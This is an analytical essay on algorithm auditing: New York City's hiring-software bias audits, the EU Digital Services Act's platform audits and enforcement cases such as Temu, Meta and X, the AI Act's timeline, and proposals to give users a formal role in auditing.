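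Job applicants can't test hiring software for bias the way users can test an image search by trying another query. An applicant usually gets a single rejection, or no reply, and can't resubmit the same application as a man or a woman to see what changes. An impact ratio can reveal a pattern that no individual applicant could detect, which is the best reason to make employers calculate one.

Applicants can also notice problems that the ratio doesn't measure. A deaf applicant may face a recorded interview without captions, and someone with a tremor may run out of time in a computer game that is supposed to test concentration. The audits don't have to cover disability, age, pregnancy or religion. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have compared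 age groups. If someone had typed in a maximum age, the software might not have counted as an automated employment decision tool, because the law's definition leaves out criteria that people set by hand.

An applicant who finds an audit may still be unable to use it. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law didn't require the reports to say that a lower ratio meant a worse result for the group, and they contained nothing about how the employer's human recruiters treated the same groups. A woman who sees a ratio of 0.75 for women might ask for a human reviewer, whose unmeasured bias could be worse.

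Contesting a decision is even harder. An applicant can't tell whether the employer broke the law without knowing how much weight it gave the software's score. There is no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. The applicant can complain to the city, but the penalties are for a missing audit or notice, not for a biased result. The applicant could also sue for discrimination under another law, but pooled data from other employers would be weak evidence of what this employer did.

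### The case for a narrow, standard metric

These gaps could be a reason for the city to require a broader audit covering more groups, more kinds of harm and the whole hiring process, which would help applicants whom the current law ignores. But a broader audit would also give the auditor more measures to choose from, and an auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to choose the ones that look best.

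A single required number limits that choice and lets outsiders compare employers, vendors and years. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by 11 auditors into one dataset only because all the auditors had to report much the same figures. The calculation needs no access to the software's code, costs little once an employer has the records, and produces a figure that US employment lawyers already understand. Several auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought a mandatory standard metric was important, provided it suited its purpose.

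The impact ratio is still only partly standardized. Auditors agree on dividing one group's rate by another's, but not always on which group to use for comparison, and they have wide discretion over the data. One auditor also objected to comparing every group with whichever did best, because analysts traditionally choose the groups to compare before seeing the results. Picking the highest and lowest rates afterwards exaggerates the differences, as the example with seven groups showed. A margin of error beside each ratio would help readers judge whether a difference is exaggerated.

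The city could fix many of the faults in these audits without making them much broader. It could require every employer to use data on all its applicants from a fixed period, calculate the impact ratio at the cutoff score that decided who advanced, and state how many applicants it left out. Wright et al. and Gerchick et al. both recommend a central public collection of audits, which would show when an employer had stopped publishing.

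People may read too much into a narrow metric. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many people from each group had applied. The city could require employers to describe the result more modestly, as a comparison of selection rates by race and sex. Employers with few applicants would still need pooled data, but the city could require them to publish their own counts next to it. Employer A would then have to post its ratio of 0.50 alongside the pooled 0.83.

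## Platform and AI audits under European Union law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires much broader audits than New York City's law, which requires only one calculation about one kind of software. The DSA's audit rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and the shopping site Temu. Each must hire an outside auditor, who chooses most of the method, to check almost everything the law requires of the service, from how it answers complaints to how its recommendation algorithms might harm children.

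### From risk assessment to fine

The yearly cycle has five steps:

1. The platform assesses the *systemic risks* of its service, such as the spread of illegal products, harm to minors and violations of fundamental rights. It must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.
3. An independent organisation audits the platform's compliance.
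4. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the platform has one month to set out what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It can reject one if it explains why and describes what it will do instead.
5. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, receives the reports. It can investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The platform must publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential material.

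The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York, but the DSA has stricter independence rules. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous year related to the matters being audited, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Even with these rules, the auditor has an interest in being hired again the next year.

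In return, the auditor gets more access than outside researchers do. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines*, add that it must also give meaningful access to its algorithmic systems, including testing environments. An auditor could therefore run experiments that a researcher with a few artificial accounts could not.

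The audit opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and failing a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A positive opinion means the auditor has "reasonable assurance" that the platform met its legal duties during the audit period. The law requires platforms to take reasonable measures against risks, not to eliminate them, so a service that receives a positive opinion may still cause harm.

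### What the first audits did

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first audit reports, which cover August 2023 to June 2024, on three duties that depend on how an algorithm behaves. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, another accounting firm, audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
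|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertising to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined |
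| Target no advertising by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that contracts make the data's controller responsible for it | Tested that the system blocks advertisements containing banned keywords |

Auditors asked three different questions about the same duty. In the first row, EY asked whether YouTube's options had any effect, but it asked only whether people could find Facebook's options. Neither test measured the size of the effect, so a setting that changed one recommendation in a hundred could pass both.

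KPMG's September 2024 report on TikTok is the most open of the four about its limits. In it, KPMG admits that it lacked the evidence to judge every change TikTok had made to its recommender systems. TikTok had retrained and altered them many times since the previous August, and an auditor who arrives at the end of the year can test only the current version. KPMG also declined to reach a conclusion (a *disclaimer of opinion*) on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating the matter.

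Solarova and colleagues find it troubling that the auditors who admitted what they couldn't test reached less favourable conclusions, while those who made unsupported claims gave passes. If that is how the system works, it rewards auditors for being less thorough. But the pattern rests on comparing one KPMG report with three by EY, so it could equally reflect the two firms' habits or real differences between the platforms. The researchers also read only the public versions of the reports. The accuracy figures missing from the YouTube report may be in a confidential annex, in which case the audit is better than it looks, although the public still can't see the figures.

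### How an audit can pass without testing the system

The clearest case is the advertising ban for minors, which applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY took this to refer to the user's stated age. Meta's policy was to show no advertisements at all to users it had identified as minors. An auditor can check such a policy by reading it, inspecting the relevant settings and looking at some accounts.

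Suppose 850 of 1,000 teenagers gave their real age at registration and the other 150 claimed to be adults. The auditor samples accounts registered to minors, finds no advertising on any of them, and correctly reports that the control works. The 150 teenagers registered as adults can receive profiled advertising every day without affecting the result, because sampling by stated age excludes them.

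Artificial accounts wouldn't necessarily do better. The TikTok advertising audit described earlier also gave the platform a date of birth for each account, so it tested how TikTok treats teenagers who give their real age. To learn about the other 150, an auditor would need accounts that are registered as adults but behave like 14-year-olds, or access to whatever the platform's software has inferred about users' ages.

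EY's reading has a legal basis, because the DSA doesn't require platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Such a requirement would reduce everyone's privacy. But a platform may already hold strong evidence of a user's age, and an auditor who defines certainty as the stated age never has to ask about that evidence.

Later evidence suggests that users' stated ages are unreliable. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram, which Meta's own terms forbid. According to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of DSA*, evidence from across the EU indicated that around 10–12% of children under 13 were on the platforms, which did not match Meta's own assessment. The finding concerns a different duty, so it doesn't prove that the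 advertising audit reached the wrong conclusion. However, an audit that relied on truthful birthdays would have missed all of these children.

### Why auditors work from documents

The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. Auditors using it inspect records and settings, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties, and repeat a procedure themselves. These familiar techniques work well for a payment system that needs two signatures, because a control that works in March will still work in April if nobody changes it. But a recommender that learns from its users every day may behave differently a month after it was tested.

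Auditors still have good reasons to use the standard. They must cover dozens of duties in a year, many of which concern staff, procedures and published reports. An experiment with artificial accounts would not reveal, for example, whether a complaints team has enough people. The law also sets no numerical threshold for any of the three duties in the table, and researchers disagree about how to measure profiling. The Commission's audit rules require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leave the rest to professional judgement. A firm that has to sign its conclusions will probably prefer a method that other auditors recognise.

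These reasons come mostly from the standard and the law. Solarova and colleagues didn't interview the auditors, and confidentiality agreements might have prevented the auditors from answering.

Relying on what a platform provides is also risky. The same paper cites an earlier study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations, which found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that every video had a plain-language explanation would have missed these false ones.

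### Testing behaviour instead

*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes supplementing ordinary audits with behavioural tests, meaning sock puppet or crowdsourced audits that run on the live platform for weeks. This would address KPMG's problem, because the tests could run throughout the year and catch a setting that stopped working in November. Auditors could also apply the same measure to every platform. Ordinary audits would still be needed, because behavioural tests can't examine security practices or governance.

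A fairly simple test could show whether the option to switch off profiling works, which an auditor can't establish just by checking that the option exists. The auditor gives two accounts very different viewing histories, switches profiling off on both, and compares their feeds. If the option works, the feeds should differ no more than those of two accounts with identical histories.

The paper's own worked example is less convincing. It proposes giving minors' and adults' accounts the same interests and counting the advertisements that match them. If minors don't see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors. This rule can fail in both directions:

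- A platform profiles nobody, and 10% of the advertisements match each account's interest by coincidence. Minors and adults get the same result, so the platform fails.
- A platform profiles everyone, but minors slightly less. Matching advertisements make up 60% of what adults see and 40% of what minors see. With enough data the difference is significant, so the platform passes.

The rule also makes a small, careless test more likely to find a violation, because small samples produce few statistically significant differences. The TikTok advertising audit avoided these errors by comparing minors with other minors who had different interests.

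The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Each platform needs its own software, invented users don't behave like real ones, and recent research found that such audits are hard to replicate. Replication matters a great deal for enforcement because a company facing a fine of several hundred million euros will repeat the test, and a court will want any difference in the results explained.

Auditors with inside access could avoid some of this by testing in the platform's test environment, where they could keep the algorithm's version fixed. Panigutti and colleagues point out that most published audit methods assume no such access, so compliance auditors would have to adapt them. The auditors would also have to check that the test version behaves like the live one.

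### How outsiders' findings get in

The yearly audit is a conversation between a company and a firm it pays, but the DSA gives outsiders several ways to contribute evidence.

A user can report illegal content to the platform, appeal if the platform rejects the report, and complain about the platform to the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator. An organisation can complain on users' behalf. The platform designs the reporting and appeal processes, and a badly designed form can keep evidence from reaching a regulator. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made reporting needlessly difficult. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, its objections included unnecessary steps and deceptive designs that might confuse or discourage people. Users who appealed also appeared to have no way to add an explanation or supporting evidence.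 This would seriously hinder a user auditor, whose case may consist of a comparison between two screenshots.

Article 40 gives researchers a separate route to platform data, with two levels of access. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply directly to the platform for publicly visible data, such as public posts and their view counts. For internal data, researchers apply through a Digital Services Coordinator, which vets them. Detailed rules for this second level took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the coordinator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

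This could answer questions that no outside method has been able to answer so far. A researcher who suspects that an algorithm shows women fewer advertisements for engineering jobs could ask for data on how it selected the advertisements, instead of inferring this from volunteers' browsers. Ordinary users can't apply, so a user with the same suspicion would have to persuade a researcher to investigate.

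The Commission has already challenged platforms over the easier level, access to public data. On the same day as its findings on Meta's forms, it preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made researchers follow burdensome procedures that left them with partial or unreliable data, as PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including by forbidding eligible researchers to scrape it. It also fined X for a misleading blue tick for paying users and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

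Campaign groups and consumer organisations can also send the Commission evidence unprompted, but no rule obliges an auditor to consider it. The DSA's preamble says that auditors should be able to use objective outside sources, such as vetted researchers' studies, and that platforms should, where appropriate, involve affected groups in assessing risks. These passages guide how people interpret the law but don't create a separate duty.

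### Outside evidence in enforcement

Temu's case shows how much simple product tests can add to a company's own risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site as a mystery shopper and test them. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission also used customs data and information from third parties.

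The test examined goods rather than an algorithm, and the "selected" chargers may not represent everything on sale. The test did not need to cover the algorithm or a representative sample, because Temu's offence was a poor risk assessment. The Commission had to show that Temu had overlooked an obvious danger and had failed to examine whether its recommender system spread illegal products, but it did not have to measure how much the recommender contributed.

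Temu's remedy resembles an algorithm audit. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the plan that the Commission accepted in October commits Temu to analyse the risks of its own service, measure the effect of its countermeasures with "reliable metrics", and examine whether its recommendations promote illegal goods. Under the DSA, such a plan must also include an independent audit of whether the company has carried it out. The Commission accepted the plan almost two years after opening the case, and has since taken up a second issue. *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns Temu's measures against illegal products, whereas the first case concerned only its assessment of the risk.

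Users' complaints contributed more directly to the Commission's preliminary finding of 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements. *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), a complaint by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes how BEUC and 13 of its member groups documented financial scams on Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026. They reported nearly 900 suspicious advertisements, and the platforms took down only 27% of them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

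The companies answered with very different numbers. Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints* quotes Google as saying it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run. Meta said it had removed over 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

All these figures could be true, because they measure different things. Meta's 92% is a share of the scams it caught, so it excludes those it missed. Meta removed the other 8%, about 13 million, only after a report. BEUC's 900 had all got past the platforms' filters already, so its 27% measures how the platforms respond to complaints, not how well they block scams. Courts did not rule on each of the 900, and some may have been legal. BEUC's test is still the right one for judging whether reporting works, which the companies' figures don't measure.

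A study for KommAustria, the Austrian regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic advertisements on Facebook and Instagram within three months.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists public outside evidence and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators among its sources. The Commission faults Meta for giving users inadequate tools to report scams and says the risk of scams remained largely unchanged over four annual risk assessments. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* presents the finding as a response to BEUC's own evidence. That is plausible, but the Commission doesn't name BEUC, and it opened its investigation in April 2024, long before the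 consumer groups began collecting evidence.

In its Temu and Meta announcements, the Commission cited test purchases, customs records and complaints as evidence, but not the yearly audits. These lists may be incomplete, and an audit could have helped investigators decide where to look without being mentioned.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) argues that platforms can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements and must engage with independent research. The group campaigns for strict enforcement, but two of its main examples, Meta's under-13s and Temu, do support its argument. Fines have also grown. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million, its largest DSA penalty up to then. Fining a platform for a biased algorithm would still be different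 from fining it for selling unsafe goods, because the Commission would have no physical product, such as a charger, to test in a laboratory.

### What the AI Act adds

The DSA applies to an AI system mainly when a very large platform adds it to its service. For example, after people used Grok to alter photographs of women, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems and models that companies sell or use, not only those on large platforms, and its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education.

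Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring software, the maker can do this assessment itself, though it will be much broader than the narrow calculation New York requires from an outside auditor.

Makers of high-risk systems must also report *serious incidents* to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. The deadline depends on the maker finding a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. A rejected applicant can seldom show that link, and the maker may miss discrimination if it doesn't look for patterns.

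Most of these requirements have not taken effect yet. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready.

| Duty or right | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions | February 2025 |
| Testing and serious-incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
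| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Right to complain to a national authority | August 2026 |
| Conformity assessment and incident reports for high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

Unusually, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain, including user auditors and campaign groups whom the system never affected. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant an investigation. In December 2026, few of the duties that a complaint could rely on apply yet. Someone who discovers that a hiring tool marks down older applicants can complain today, but the duties that its maker would have broken don't start for another year. Until then, discrimination and data-protection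 law would be the better route.

### Proposals for a formal role for users

Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, argues that third-party audits can't resolve the conflict of interest in self-auditing as long as the audited platform controls the information. Users have some of that information, because they know what they gave the platform and what it showed them, but no individual user has enough. In Hacohen's example, users in Namibia can't find out whether Facebook manipulates them more aggressively than it manipulates Italians unless they can see the Italians' data.

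The article proposes several remedies besides a legal safe harbour for researchers:

- Governments could run public forums where users share suspicions and coordinate tests, with experts on hand to advise them.
- Regulators could pay a bounty to users who submit a reasoned hypothesis and some initial evidence, if it leads to an investigation. US financial regulators already reward whistleblowers.
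- "Auditing trusts" could collect data from many users, with a legal duty to act in those users' interests. Governments would vet them, much as coordinators vet researchers under Article 40, and could make platforms supply the data automatically.

Solarova and colleagues would instead let outside researchers take part in the audits, either as recognised auditors or by checking other auditors' results. They also mention rotating audit firms and creating publicly funded ones, which would make an auditor's next contract depend less on giving a favourable opinion.

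The most obvious objection to paying people to report suspected faults is that many reports will be false alarms. A regulator might receive 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe a real fault. If its staff recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly accept 5% of the others, they will send investigators 90 real faults and 495 false alarms, so only 15% of those cases will be real. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave 81 real faults and about 25 false alarms, raising the share of real faults to 77%. Replication would therefore improve such a scheme more than better forms would, but it needs funding.

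Hacohen's condition for the bounty is also too generous. The first complaint about the Apple Card would have earned a reward, although New York's regulator, which opened an investigation soon afterwards, found no unlawful discrimination. The article also presents suspected harms as confirmed when it describes participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues as having found over 150 "actual biases". They had submitted 160 reports of behaviour that might be harmful.

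Manipulation is harder to address, because a second check helps only if it is independent of the first. A competitor, a political campaign or a gang of scammers whose accounts a platform has closed could send hundreds of matching reports with edited screenshots. An auditor with inside access could look up whether the platform showed the reported advertisement to that account on the day claimed, which no other user can confirm. This would mean linking reports to accounts, which people reporting sensitive harms may not want.

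Auditing trusts would be expensive and need many participants. One Australian project that Hacohen describes persuaded over 1,000 people to install a browser plug-in and collected more than 350 million search results, but it had public research funding. Few people will join a trust that has too few members to discover anything. Hacohen would allow governments to require users to share some kinds of data, which would solve the recruitment problem but remove the consent that made user audits attractive.

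The dispute about proof would be easier to settle if the law distinguished between the purposes of evidence. Panigutti and colleagues separate studies that uncover an unknown risk from those that measure a known one. A handful of user reports can uncover a risk but can almost never measure one. The DSA could require auditors to publish a list of the credible outside findings they received, say which ones they tested, and explain why they set the others aside. A consumer group's 900 advertisements, or two dozen matching complaints about a recommendation, would be enough to get onto that list, without users having to prove their case. A negative opinion would require a test that the auditor had repeated, and a fine would require evidence that still held up after the company replied, so a platform wouldn't be held responsible for a fault that only the complainant had seen.
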